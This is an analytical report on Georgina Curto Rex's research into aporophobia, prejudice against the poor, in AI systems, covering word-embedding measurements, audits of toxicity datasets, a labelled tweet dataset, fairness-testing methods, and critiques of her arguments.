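# Georgina Curto Rex on aporophobia as a neglected category in AI fairness

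## What aporophobia means and how Curto applies it to AI

Aporophobia is rejection, aversion, fear and contempt towards the poor because they are poor. The Spanish philosopher Adela Cortina coined the word in the 1990s for a prejudice that she thought people might fail to notice as long as it had no name. Georgina Curto Rex, a researcher at the United Nations University Institute in Macau, has since applied the concept to artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems learn from human text and records, and they reproduce many of the prejudices in them. Curto argues that researchers on AI fairness, who try to find and reduce those prejudices, have concentrated on race and gender and neglected prejudice against poor people.

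Curto has a first degree in translation and an executive MBA, and before her academic posts she worked as an entrepreneurship consultant for Barcelona City Council's development agency, according to United Nations University's *Georgina Curto Rex*. Her doctoral thesis was on AI and bias against the poor. Flavio Comim, who heads a research group on social, economic and ethical questions at the IQS School of Management in Barcelona, supervised it, and Cortina sat on the jury, according to IQS's *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion*. Curto then held two research posts at the University of Notre Dame in the United States before moving to Macau. She co-wrote the studies behind her argument, an early one with Comim and others, and several later ones with Svetlana Kiritchenko, Isar Nejadgholi and Kathleen Fraser of the National Research Council Canada.

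### Cortina's concept

The word joins the Greek *aporos*, a person without means, to the ending of "xenophobia". In an interview with Tomàs (2023), Cortina dated it to 1995, when she had a column in the Spanish newspaper *ABC*. Speakers at a Mediterranean congress in Barcelona had begun to talk about xenophobia, and it occurred to her that Spaniards do not reject foreigners as such, since they are delighted with tourists. Some accounts, including the notice from IQS, date the word to 2017, when her book *Aporofobia, el rechazo al pobre* came out and the Spanish Royal Academy added the word to its dictionary. The book's English translation followed in 2022.

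Cortina compares two groups of foreigners. Host countries welcome tourists, investors and international students, who bring money, while refugees and poor migrants meet with hostility. If foreignness were the whole cause, she reasons, both groups would be treated alike. She adds that even within families, where nobody is foreign, people keep quiet about a poor relative and show off a successful one. The comparison between foreigners is informal, and the groups differ in more than wealth, since tourists, for example, go home again.

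Cortina explains aversion to the poor through reciprocity. She accepts the economist Amartya Sen's description of the poor as people without the basic capabilities to pursue lives they have reason to value, and adds that they seem to have nothing to offer in return. People in an exchange society give in order to receive, trading favours and votes as well as money, so they exclude anyone who seems unable to give something back. The psychologist Nick Haslam, reviewing the book in *Aporophobia* (Social Science Space, 2023), describes how she grounds this in neuroscience, with a "contractualist brain" that expects a return and turns against those who give none. She does not defend this exclusion. Ortega Esquembre (2019), in *La aporofobia como desafío antropológico*, reads the book as a protest against the limits of cooperation and reciprocity. As remedies, Cortina proposes mutual recognition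 of dignity and economic institutions that eliminate poverty.

### Three borderline cases

Aporophobia is an attitude to poor people rather than to poverty itself, but the two attitudes can be hard to tell apart. For *Tackling Social Bias against the Poor* (2025), Curto, Kiritchenko and colleagues labelled 1,816 tweets by hand. They count the belief that all homeless people are drug addicts as aporophobic, but not the view that drug addiction can lead to homelessness, which is a claim about how people become poor. Yet one of their examples of direct aporophobia is a paraphrased tweet whose writer calls being homeless the scariest thing in the world. The writer seems to fear homelessness itself, and a person can fear that while sympathising with homeless people.

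Aporophobia is hard to separate from xenophobia in posts that set one group of poor people against another. In another post from the same dataset, the writer complains that the country is overrun with refugees and fails to protect its own homeless. Curto and colleagues also label this post direct aporophobia, and they treat such posts as a sign that aporophobia and xenophobia aggravate each other. But the writer sides with poor compatriots, at least in words. Since both groups are poor, poverty alone cannot explain the preference, and one could equally read the post as xenophobia with the homeless as a pretext.

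Class prejudice can be based on accent, schooling, manners and family as well as money, so it can target people who are not poor. The researchers dropped "trailer trash" from their search terms because Twitter users mostly used it as a personal insult, for instance against a woman who, in one user's opinion, did not belong in Congress. Such insults use the image of the poor to express contempt for someone who is not poor. The researchers excluded the term for practical reasons and did not present the choice as a theory of class. They also kept "lower class", so their data mix class prejudice with aporophobia to some degree.

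### Criticism of the concept

Haslam thinks the concept is valuable but overstretched. He argues that the poor face indifference as well as fear and contempt, and that indifference does at least as much harm. Separate neighbourhoods and national borders, he says, help people avoid seeing poverty. He also thinks the concept neglects moral judgement, because people distinguish between the poor who deserve help and those who brought their trouble on themselves, and despise only the latter. As evidence he cites Australian research on public attitudes to poverty, unemployment and benefits. Respondents judged the working poor no less sympathetically than other workers, but they judged unemployed people more harshly, and unemployed people on benefits more harshly still.

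He rejects Cortina's claim that aporophobia underlies other hostilities. He points out that people also distrust wealthy foreigners, and that much of the anger at asylum seekers in Australia is about how they arrived. He prefers to think of prejudices as layers that add up.

A defender of Cortina could fairly reply on the moral point that a brain that responds to free riders with "moralistic aggression", as Haslam's own summary puts it, is already making a moral judgement. The Australian finding doesn't separate reciprocity from deservingness, because the working poor do give something in return, namely their work. It is evidence against an aversion to low income as such, but not against reciprocity. A better test would be how people respond to someone who can offer nothing and is plainly not at fault, such as a person with a severe disability. People should exclude that person if reciprocity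 governs their response, and sympathise if deservingness does. Pérez Zafrilla (2025) repairs the account in another way, by adding the psychology of status, including how people who recognise themselves as poor behave.

The claim that aporophobia underlies all other hostilities is harder to defend. Cortina protects it by treating any position of weakness as a form of poverty, which makes the claim true by definition. Curto doesn't need the claim, because she and her co-authors write about people who live in poverty. They say that bias against these people intersects with racism and sexism and worsens them, which is close to Haslam's layers. Haslam's point about indifference applies more to Curto's work than to Cortina's, because Curto looks for aporophobia in what people write, and people who ignore the poor write nothing about them.

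### From prejudice to discrimination

Curto's vocabulary comes largely from *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954) by the American psychologist Gordon Allport. In *Are AI systems biased against the poor?*, Curto, Jojoa Acosta and colleagues (2022) explain that people ordinarily sort one another into categories and generalise from past experience, because they don't have time to get to know everyone in detail. A generalisation that is both too broad and mistaken is a prejudice, and a prejudice about a social category is a stereotype. Drawing on later research into how speakers share stereotypes, they add that a stereotype becomes bias when people pass it on through language, and hearers take it up and repeat it. Discrimination is an act of exclusion that results from prejudice.

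"Bias" is therefore a narrower word here than in most writing on AI, where it can also mean that a system makes more errors for one group than for another. In Curto's sense, a biased text is evidence of what people believe, but it does not show whether anyone then loses a flat or a job. The 2022 paper is inconsistent about how often bias against the poor results in discrimination. In the abstract it "often leads to discrimination", while in the conclusion it leads "inevitably to discriminatory acts". The study measured associations between words, which cannot show which claim is correct.

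Allport also ranked the actions that follow from prejudice by severity, from hostile talk (which he called antilocution) through avoidance, discrimination and physical attack to extermination. In 2025 Curto and colleagues based their classification of tweets on this scale. They reason that a tweet can itself be hostile talk or an expression of fear, but can only report acts such as an eviction or a beating. Their example for the most severe level, a sentence saying that poor people should be euthanised, does not fit this rule because it expresses a wish and does not report an act.

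### Equal opportunity and blame

In the 2022 paper, Curto and colleagues argue that people blame the poor because of the rhetoric of equal opportunity, a principle valued in most welfare states. This rhetoric is meant to help people out of poverty, but it also makes each person responsible for getting out. If everyone has the same chance, it seems to follow that the rich earned their position through hard work and intelligence, and that the poor failed through some fault of their own and deserve their poverty.

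Curto considers the premise about equal chances false because people's circumstances differ from birth. Curto, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023), in *The crime of being poor*, cite an estimate that 7.8% of Americans who start in the bottom fifth of incomes reach the top fifth, a smaller share than in Britain, France, Italy or Sweden. With fully equal chances, the figure would be 20%. Americans overestimate their chances of moving up, while Europeans underestimate theirs.

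In the 2022 paper, Curto and colleagues describe the damage at three levels. Rich countries hold poor countries responsible for their own poverty and put off fairer terms of trade. Within a country, policymakers have to show which poor people are victims of bad luck before they can help them. Poor people also come to share others' low opinion of them, which makes failure more likely. The authors note that this judgement can shift, as it did when badly paid delivery and hospital workers gained public esteem during the Covid-19 pandemic.

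The argument conflates the belief that opportunities ought to be equal with the belief that they already are. Only the second gives people a reason to blame the poor, since someone who thinks opportunities should be equal but sees that they aren't has a reason to excuse them. The argument should therefore target the mistaken belief that opportunities are already equal, which Curto's strongest evidence, the gap between real and imagined mobility, directly concerns. The link from this belief to hostility remains a conjecture in her work. In 2023 Curto and colleagues found that tweets associated poverty with crime most strongly in the United States, followed by Canada, and offered the two countries' shared story of a "land of opportunity" as a potential explanation. That explanation does not cover South Africa, which came a close third.

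### The argument and its two aims

Across these papers Curto's argument has four premises:

1. Aporophobia is a distinct prejudice. Racism, sexism and xenophobia do not account for it, although it often makes them worse.
2. It is present in the text from which AI systems learn. The first evidence came from the 2022 study of word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers according to the company they keep.
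3. Researchers on AI bias have overlooked it, and so have social scientists.
4. It obstructs the reduction of poverty, because governments find it harder to pass measures for people whom the public considers undeserving.

She concludes that researchers and policymakers should recognise aporophobia, measure it and counter it.

The first premise contains a tension, because in the 2022 paper Curto and colleagues call bias against the poor both a neglected type of discrimination and a factor that aggravates the historical types. Both can be true, but they call for different measurements. Researchers could test for a distinct prejudice by changing only wealth while keeping race and sex the same. To test whether poverty aggravates other prejudices, they would need to compare combinations, for example whether being poor hurts a Black applicant's chances more than a white applicant's. The fourth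 premise is the most ambitious, since it links what people say to what they will vote for, and their votes to how many people remain poor.

Curto also has two purposes, which the premises do not support equally. Her Notre Dame profile, ND-IBM Technology Ethics Lab's *Georgina Curto Rex*, lists both mitigating bias against the poor and using AI to help make policy that reduces poverty by acting on discrimination. In 2025 Curto and colleagues called the first "ethical AI," which means removing bias from AI systems, and the second "AI for social impact," which means using AI to detect and reduce bias in society. They place their paper in the second category and cite the 2022 study under the first. But the 2022 study had already described bias in AI as a mirror that shows prejudices nobody notices offline. It also expressed doubt that engineers could solve the problem by correcting the systems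 alone, because there is no value-free standard to correct them to.

The two aims require opposite treatment of the same finding. For an engineer building a hiring tool, an association between "poor" and "inferior" is a defect to remove, but a researcher studying what a society thinks of its poor needs to keep that association as data. The third premise is a complaint about AI fairness research, so it belongs mainly to the first aim, while the 2025 dataset and the tweet classifiers trained on it serve the second. A classifier that finds aporophobic tweets can inform a government about public opinion, but it does not make a credit-scoring system fairer to poor applicants.

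## Whether AI fairness research leaves poverty out

The best evidence for Curto's third premise, that researchers on AI bias have overlooked aporophobia, is an audit of the data behind toxicity classifiers, which are models that learn to recognise abusive text from human-labelled examples. In *Aporophobia: An Overlooked Type of Toxic Language Targeting the Poor*, Kiritchenko, Curto and colleagues (2023) searched nine widely used English datasets for phrases such as "poor people", "homeless" and "on welfare". The phrases appeared in 168 of 312,735 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and annotators had labelled 7 of those 168 toxic. In another dataset, they appeared in 51 of 99,996 tweets, of which 9 were labelled toxic.

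The team blames the way researchers collect such data. Researchers usually search for words that are common in abuse about gender, ethnicity or religion, so they miss abuse of the poor. The audit has a smaller gap of the same kind, because its search terms left out insults such as "redneck", on the reasoning that people and models detect open abuse more easily.

Only Civil Comments, a collection of two million comments from news sites, has many mentions of the poor (19,140), because its makers took every comment without filtering. Annotators labelled over 95% of these mentions non-toxic, which Kiritchenko and colleagues read as a further sign of neglect. That inference is weak because annotators labelled only 6% of all comments in the test set toxic, so a rate of 4.5% for comments about the poor is not unusual.

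Of the 11,701 toxic comments in the test set, 93 mention the poor. The team then read these and found that only 21 were aporophobic, while the rest attacked someone else. They also read a random sample of 300 comments that mention the poor and that every annotator had rated non-toxic, and judged 54 (18%) aporophobic.

Finally, they ran three publicly available classifiers on both groups. The classifiers flagged 57%, 67% and 86% of the 21 toxic comments, but only 0%, 2% and 7% of the 54 others. On toxic comments in general, all three flagged between 83% and 86%. Because the first group has only 21 comments, each one changes the rate by almost five percentage points. The low rates on the 54 are less surprising because two of the three classifiers were trained on the labels in Civil Comments, and therefore to pass what its annotators passed.

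### Blindness or a wider definition

Kiritchenko and colleagues conclude that aporophobia is so deeply rooted in society that none of the annotators noticed it in the 54 comments. But the annotators were judging toxicity, which Civil Comments defines as "general incivility that would likely prompt users to leave the discussion", while the researchers looked for any explicit or implicit rejection, aversion or contempt towards poor or homeless people. A polite comment that poor people are lazy fits the researchers' definition but arguably not the Civil Comments one.

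The audit doesn't show that annotators overlook contempt for the poor in particular, because it has no comparison with other groups. Researchers could draw a similar sample of comments that mention women or immigrants and that every annotator rated non-toxic, then count how many imply contempt for those groups. A share close to 18% would suggest that the annotators overlook implicit prejudice in general.

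Later work by the same team gives some support to the wider definition. Two annotators used detailed guidelines to label tweets for the team's 2025 dataset, but agreed on only 71% of them. Curto and colleagues say that aporophobia is hard to define precisely in borderline cases, and that most aporophobic posts do not break social media platforms' safety rules. A classifier that lets such posts through may therefore be working as its developers intended.

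Either way, anyone who wants to find aporophobia in text can't rely on these datasets, because most of it is probably in comments labeled non-toxic.

### The legal explanation

The audit left out datasets made only for hate speech. Kiritchenko and colleagues explain that socioeconomic status (a person's position by income, wealth, education and occupation) does not define a protected group in law. Makers of hate-speech datasets follow the legal lists of protected groups, so none of their definitions of hate speech includes the poor.

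This is plausible for hate speech, which is partly a legal category, but less so for bias research as a whole. Two of the best-known tests of bias in language models, CrowS-Pairs and BBQ, took their categories largely from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's list, but both also include socioeconomic status, which federal employment law does not protect. Convenience is probably a second cause. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, found that researchers most often justify their focus on gender by citing the large labelled datasets already available for it.

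### Evidence against the claim of neglect

Two well-known books covered algorithms and poverty before Curto's first paper. In *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), the mathematician Cathy O'Neil described how for-profit colleges and payday lenders use data to target advertising at people in financial need. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks studied automated decisions on welfare in Indiana, housing for homeless people in Los Angeles and child protection in Pennsylvania. Curto and colleagues cite both authors in their 2022 paper but still write that the literature has no evidence of bias against the poor. That claim is defensible only in Curto's narrow sense of bias, the expression of prejudice in language. In the ordinary sense of bias, Eubanks's cases do count as evidence, and they show harm to poor people more directly than associations between words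 do.

In their audit, Kiritchenko and colleagues name only one dataset made for particular targets of abuse that covers poor people. It is a 2020 collection of patronising and condescending language by Carla Pérez-Almendros and colleagues.

The benchmarks are stronger evidence against the claim. For *CrowS-Pairs* (2020), Nangia, Vania and colleagues paid American crowdworkers to write pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as "People who live in trailer parks are alcoholics" and the same sentence with "mansions" instead of "trailer parks". A model counts as biased if it usually assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence. The category for socioeconomic status and occupation is the third largest of nine, with 172 of 1,508 pairs, though some of these may concern jobs rather than poverty. All three models that the team tested showed bias in every category.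 The 2022 study by Curto and her co-authors therefore did not provide the first data on bias against the poor in language models, but it may have provided the first on word embeddings.

CrowS-Pairs also offers evidence on whether annotators overlook aporophobia. Other crowdworkers checked each pair, and they recognised these sentences as stereotypes when asked to look for them. The comparison with the 54 news comments is rough, because the CrowS-Pairs sentences are blunter and their writers earned a bonus for covering several categories, but it suggests that the wording of the question affects annotators' answers.

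BBQ is a set of multiple-choice questions about short scenes. In one, Sharon comes from a low-income family and Helen from a rich one, and the question is which of them will be an inattentive parent. The scene gives no evidence either way, so the right answer is that nobody can know, and a model that keeps choosing Sharon is relying on a stereotype. According to a later study, *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-role Debates as Feedback for Bias Mitigation in LLMs* (2024), 6,864 of the 58,492 questions are about socioeconomic status, almost as many as about race (6,880), and another 11,160 combine status with race. These totals somewhat overstate how well BBQ covers status, because Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021) generated the questions from templates, with 25 for status and 50 each for race and gender.

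A benchmark with a category for poverty may still test for stereotypes that people don't share in every country. Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2025), in *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, report that BBQ links drug use to poor people, but researchers adapting it for Korea found that Koreans associate drugs with the upper classes.

### What the surveys count

None of the 2025 and 2026 surveys discussed here gives the share of fairness papers that study poverty, so the evidence is indirect. Ghosh and Wilson reviewed 189 papers on bias published over ten years in four leading venues. Gender appears in 79.9% of them, race or ethnicity in 30.2%, age in 20.6%, religion in 19.1% and nationality in 13.2%. They give no figure for socioeconomic status, and only one of the 189 titles mentions it. Titles understate the coverage, since CrowS-Pairs is among the 189 and covers socioeconomic status without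 mentioning it in its title. Gamboa and colleagues reviewed 106 papers on languages other than English and found socioeconomic status among 24 dimensions of bias, but also gave no count for it.

An earlier survey, *Impoverished Language Technology* (Cercas Curry, Talat and Hovy, 2024), counted relevant papers by searching titles and abstracts in the main archive of language-technology research for terms such as "social class" and "income". It found only 20 papers that engaged with the subject, and many of those used language to estimate people's income or class, which has little to do with prejudice. The search missed CrowS-Pairs, BBQ and the 2023 audit because their abstracts use none of the terms. The true count is therefore higher than 20, but even several times that number would be small for an archive of about 100,000 papers.

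More recent work treats socioeconomic status as a standard category, though seldom as the main subject. *Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (2025) lists it as a bias and notes that only some legal systems protect it. The Chinese benchmark *McBE* (2025) also includes it and cites Chinese labour and disability law as the basis. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests six models on BBQ's questions that combine race and socioeconomic status. *SocioEval* (2026), a benchmark for socioeconomic bias, still calls the subject "relatively unexplored".

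Tests of systems that make decisions about people cover poverty less consistently. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) presents a method for auditing hiring software and checks for bias by sex, race and age using Adult, a standard set of US census records. These records show whether each person earns more than 50,000 dollars, and the study treats earning more than that as a decision to advance the applicant. People with lower incomes therefore count as rejected applicants, so nobody could use the same data to test whether the software is unfair to them.

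The claim that AI fairness research neglects poverty was too broad when Curto and her colleagues first made it, and it is weaker now for language-model benchmarks. It still holds for the toxicity datasets they audited, and it is fairly accurate as a comparison, since researchers still study gender and race far more than poverty.

### What a test by sex can miss

A fairness test by protected attribute divides people by a characteristic, such as sex, that the law forbids as a basis for unequal treatment, and compares how a system treats the groups. One common version, demographic parity, requires the same share of favourable decisions in every group. Another, equal opportunity, requires the same share among the people in each group who merit a favourable decision, such as loan applicants who would repay.

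An invented example shows what the second version can miss. Suppose that 740 loan applicants would repay, and 100 of them are poor. A model approves 50 of the poor applicants (50%) and 512 of the other 640 (80%). If half of each group are women and approvals split evenly between the sexes, the model approves 25 poor women and 256 other women, or 76% of the 370 women. The figure for men is the same. The model passes the test by sex, although a poor applicant who would repay is much less likely to get the loan than one who is not poor.

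Because poverty is more common in some ethnic groups, a test by ethnicity can detect the problem, but only faintly. If a minority makes up 60 of the 100 poor applicants and 160 of the 640 others, the model approves 72% of the minority and 78% of the majority. This gap is 6 points, compared with 30 between poor applicants and the others. The lender could also close the ethnic gap by approving 13 more minority applicants who are not poor, which would not help the poor applicants.

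Lenders' models can learn bias against poorer people from past decisions. *Mapping Poverty Challenges to AI-driven Solutions*, by Lein, Borah and colleagues, describes how income bracket or neighbourhood can become an unstated barrier for new customers when a bank trains a model on its earlier ones. The paper recommends that developers evaluate models by income as well as by gender and race.

Roy, Rizou and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Socio-Economic Parity through the Lens of EU AI Act*, looked for the same effect in the Adult census records. They trained a classifier to give men and women similar results within each occupation, then split people by capital gains, as a stand-in for wealth. The classifier predicted a high income for about 90% of men and 86% of women in the top 5% by capital gains, but for only 24% of men and 22% of women in the rest. People with large capital gains do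 tend to have high incomes, so much of the gap between the wealth groups may be accurate prediction. The loan example avoids this problem because it compares only people who would repay.

### Objections to adding poverty

The obvious remedy is to treat poverty as one more attribute in the test, and there are four difficulties with that.

Poverty is a matter of degree, so researchers have to choose a cutoff. Roy and her co-authors set theirs at the top 5%, which puts most of the middle class among the "underprivileged". A tester can reduce this problem by reporting results for several income bands instead of two groups. Income alone is also a poor guide to social position. Cercas Curry and colleagues note that measuring status accurately takes at least four questions, while researchers usually record gender or race with one.

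Fairness tests already cover characteristics that can change, such as age, religion and disability, so the fact that poverty can change is a weaker objection to including it than it seems. The decision under test can itself change whether someone is poor, since a loan may lift them out of poverty and a refusal may push them into it, but the test should consider their situation when the system decides.

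The third difficulty is missing data. Questions about money are intrusive, and many organisations never ask them. Type of insurance may serve as a stand-in. The health-technology company Anterior, in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), used it to audit software that reviews requests for treatment. The company had patients' insurance type for 1,929 of 7,166 cases but race or ethnicity for only 920, so missing data is not a reason to leave out poverty in particular. Another option is to use the neighbourhood, although its average can be wrong about any one resident. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2025) links census records from California to an index of local deprivation, and finds differences in income between areas that race and sex do not capture.

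The last objection is the most serious. A lender may lawfully consider income because it affects whether a borrower can repay, and a welfare office has to consider it. Demographic parity would in effect forbid the lender from considering income. Equal opportunity would not, because it compares only applicants who would repay. But lenders learn who repays only from people they have lent to. The objection is much weaker in hiring, since an applicant's poverty is rarely evidence of how well they would do the job.

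Roy and colleagues propose a measure under which poorer people in each group should receive favourable decisions at the overall rate, with extra weight for those who make more effort, such as by working longer hours. This brings back the practice of judging who is deserving, which Curto objects to, because a poor person who can't work long hours counts for less. Curto doesn't discuss the proposal, but her account of how people blame the poor is a reason to be wary of it.

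### Poverty as an aggravating factor

Curto instead treats poverty as a factor that aggravates other forms of discrimination. In 2022, Curto and colleagues based this idea on the work of two critics of the habit of considering one attribute at a time.

In 1989 the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw described single-axis thinking, which treats race and sex as separate grounds of discrimination. In one case she discussed, Black women had sued General Motors over layoffs by seniority, which affected them most because the company had not hired Black women until 1964. The court refused to let them combine race and sex in one claim. The company had long hired white women, so the court found no sex discrimination, and it told the plaintiffs to pursue race separately. The information scholar Anna Lauren Hoffmann argued in 2019 that researchers on fair algorithms had adopted the same thinking from antidiscrimination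 law and so overlook people who are disadvantaged in several ways at once.

The loan example can show what they mean. Suppose the model still approves 50 poor applicants, but 20 of them are women and 30 are men. Poor women who would repay now have a 40% chance of approval, and poor men 60%. The test by sex shows a much smaller gap, 75% for women and 77% for men, because poor applicants are a small part of the total. A tester has to compare combinations of sex and poverty to see that poverty is making things worse for women. But each added attribute makes the groups smaller, and this example already has only 50 poor women who would repay.

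Treating poverty only as an aggravating factor would miss the original version of the example, in which poverty puts men and women at the same 30-point disadvantage. There is no sexism for poverty to aggravate, yet poor applicants are treated worse. Kiritchenko and colleagues illustrate aggravation by contrasting a rich and a poor woman from the same ethnic minority, but this shows only that poverty has an effect, not that the effect is larger for minority women than for anyone else. This approach also leaves practical difficulties, since a tester must still find out who is poor. Its main advantage is legal, because a complaint about race or sex can include poverty even where poverty alone gives no right to complain.

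## Measurements of bias against the poor in text and AI models

The evidence for Curto's second premise, about the text AI systems learn from, begins with the 2022 study of word embeddings. Each word's list of numbers can be pictured as an arrow. The smaller the angle between two arrows, the more alike the contexts in which the two words appear. Curto and colleagues used these angles to test whether hostile words lie closer to "poor" than to "rich".

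### Angles between words

The team began with 17 expressions from Cortina's work for rejection of the poor and expanded them into 262 synonyms, antonyms and related words, some favourable and some unfavourable. They used three pretrained word embeddings. One was trained on Google News articles with Word2Vec, and the other two were trained on Wikipedia and Twitter with GloVe.

The team measured each word's angle to "poor" and its angle to "rich", then subtracted the first from the second to get what they call the aporophobia bias indicator. In the Google News embedding, "substandard" is 1.025 radians from "poor" and 1.505 from "rich". The second figure is close to a right angle (1.571 radians), at which two words have no measurable similarity. Its score is therefore 0.480, the highest among the 26 unfavourable words the team lists for this embedding. "Dreadful" (0.411), "mediocre" (0.395)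 and "inferior" (0.303) come next.

Some favourable words lie closer to "rich", such as "attractive" (−0.140) and "pleasure" (−0.126). Others lie closer to "poor", including "sympathy" (0.152) and "politeness" (0.064), and the team suggests that these reflect an expectation that the poor should be subservient. That may be true of politeness, but people feel sympathy for the poor, so its closeness to "poor" could as easily reflect goodwill. If both hostile and kind words near "poor" are treated as signs of prejudice, hardly any result could be evidence against prejudice.

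### The double meaning of "poor"

The four highest-scoring terms all fit "poor" in the sense of low quality, as in "poor results". Words for hostility to people score much lower, with "contempt" at 0.057, "insult" at 0.043 and "hate speech" at 0.020. Of the four words in Cortina's definition of aporophobia, only "fear" (0.156) scores above 0.1.

As a check, the team scored 166 neutral words, such as the names of plants, animals and planets. Only four reached about 0.1, which the team takes as validation of the method. But 9 of the 26 unfavourable words, including "rejection", "aversion" and "contempt", are also below 0.1, so they score no higher than some neutral words. The check also can't rule out the double meaning, because the names of plants and planets don't describe quality. A better control would use words that describe bad objects but not people, such as "defective". If "defective"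 scored as high as "substandard", the high scores would probably have little to do with poverty.

Curto and colleagues acknowledge the problem, urge caution in interpreting the results, and recommend repeating the study with words such as "homeless" and "unemployed". They also think researchers should ask why "poor" has negative connotations at all, as others have done for "black" and "white". That question is reasonable, but it concerns the history of the language, which researchers can't learn from the angles between vectors for present-day words.

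The double meaning also affects the comparison between news and Twitter. Words that express beliefs, such as "mediocre" and "inferior", score higher in Google News, while words closer to hostile action, such as "insult", "rejection" and "hate speech", score higher on Twitter. The team had not expected this, and suggests that news media may express more biased beliefs than individuals do. The belief words may instead score higher in news because journalists often write about poor results and poor performance. The two embeddings also come from different algorithms, which could produce some of the difference. The Twitter and Wikipedia embeddings both use GloVe, and the action words again tend to score higher on Twitter, so the finding about Twitter is somewhat firmer than the one about news.

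In *The Geometry of Culture*, an earlier study of class in embeddings, Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018) relied less on any single word. They took several pairs of opposites, such as "richest" and "poorest" or "affluence" and "poverty", and averaged the differences between the two words in each pair to get a direction from poor to rich. They could then place any other word along it. Because "poverty" seldom means low quality, averaging should reduce the influence of the second meaning of "poor".

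Kozlowski and colleagues also compared their results with a survey in which 398 Americans rated 59 items, including foods, sports and occupations, on a scale from working class to upper class. The ratings correlated with the items' positions in four embeddings at between 0.40 and 0.60, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlations for gender were higher, at 0.78 to 0.90, so embeddings capture class less well. In the published version, Kozlowski and colleagues (2019) separate affluence from other aspects of class, such as education, status and cultivated taste. Neither version measures contempt for poor people, since a sport can seem working class without anyone despising those who play it. But Curto and her co-authors could have placed their hostile words along such a class direction and compared the results with a survey of attitudes to the poor. Without a survey, their scores show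 how writers use words, but not how closely this matches what people believe.

### Tweets about poverty and crime

For their later studies, Curto and her co-authors collected English tweets from 25 August to 23 November 2022. To avoid the double meaning of "poor", they never searched for the word alone, but for phrases such as "the poor", "poor people", "homeless" and "on welfare". For the first measurement, which concerned crime, they also collected tweets about the rich. They split all the tweets into sentences, about 1.36 million about the poor and 1.92 million about the rich.

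They then counted the sentences that contained any of nine words, including "crime", "criminals", "jail" and "arrested". Their crime-poverty bias is the percentage for the poor minus the percentage for the rich. The last column below, added for this report, is the first percentage divided by the second.

| Country | Sentences about the poor that mention crime (%) | Sentences about the rich that mention crime (%) | Crime-poverty bias (points) | Ratio |
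|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.4 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Canada | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| South Africa | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Kenya | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| United Kingdom | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Nigeria | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Australia | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| India | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

Subtraction exaggerates the differences between countries, because American users mention crime more often whether they are writing about the poor or the rich. The American score is more than four times the British one, but the ratios are much closer, at 2.8 for the United States and 1.8 for Britain. The United States ranks first and India last on both measures.

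A more serious problem is that the measure counts words regardless of what the writer meant. "Put the homeless in jail" raises a country's score, and so does a sentence that objects to calling all homeless people criminals. A report that police arrested two people for beating a homeless man would also raise it, even though the poor person is the victim. Curto and colleagues defend counting the objections by arguing that people only deny a stereotype if it exists. The objections are fair evidence that the stereotype exists, but counting them would make a country where many people defended the poor against it look more prejudiced than one where nobody did.

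The team also compared the scores with each country's crime rate, poverty, inequality and unemployment to see whether they reflect real conditions. It found no correlation and concluded that prejudice or culture was a more likely cause. Eight countries are too few to establish much, and none of these indicators shows whether poor people commit crimes, are victims of them or are arrested more often than the rich. Laws could also affect the scores, since many cities in rich countries punish sleeping rough, and arguments about such laws would put "homeless" and "arrest" in the same sentence.

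### The DRAX dataset

Curto and colleagues labelled 1,816 tweets from the same collection by hand to separate hostile tweets from sympathetic ones. In the resulting 2025 dataset, DRAX (Direct and Reported Aporophobia on X), 520 tweets (29%) express aporophobia directly, 723 (40%) report or criticise the aporophobia of others, and the remaining 573 do neither. Agreement between the annotators was 71%, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.57 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They settled their disagreements by discussion.

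The team used the dataset to build a taxonomy with three levels: whether the aporophobia is direct or reported, the degree of hostile action on Allport's scale, and the theme. Direct tweets commonly link poor people with drugs, mental illness, crime, bad hygiene or laziness, or express fear of homeless people. Reporting tweets often accuse politicians of blaming the poor, or the police and courts of treating them more harshly. Only the first level is labeled in the dataset, so nobody can yet use it to count how often each theme occurs.

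DRAX also cannot show how common aporophobia is on Twitter. Few tweets express it, so a random sample would have given the annotators little to label. The team therefore ran a program that sorted 600,000 tweets into 142 topics, and picked the 15 that seemed most relevant, such as drug addiction, refugees, crime and homeless encampments. The 29% is the share of direct aporophobia in a sample the team selected in order to find it. The program also left about 42% of the tweets outside any topic, and none of those are in DRAX.

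Comparisons between regions have a related weakness. Direct aporophobia makes up 34% of the North American tweets, 27% of the European ones and 18% of the South Asian ones, and the researchers wonder whether belief in the American dream explains the North American figure. They tried to sample each topic equally from every region, but some regions had too few tweets on some topics. Because 57% of the tweets on refugees and immigrants express direct aporophobia, far more than on other topics, a different mix of topics could by itself produce a regional difference. Random samples from each region would show whether the regions differ, but the annotators would have to read many more tweets.

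The team also trained classifiers on the first two months of tweets and tested them on the third. The best, a language model called RoBERTa, reached an F1 score of 64%. F1 combines the share of a classifier's positive answers that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. RoBERTa gave the right label 64% of the time, compared with 39% for always answering "reporting". GPT-4o, which saw only a definition and nine examples, scored 63%. The two annotators did not at first agree with each other much more often than that, so these scores are better than they look.

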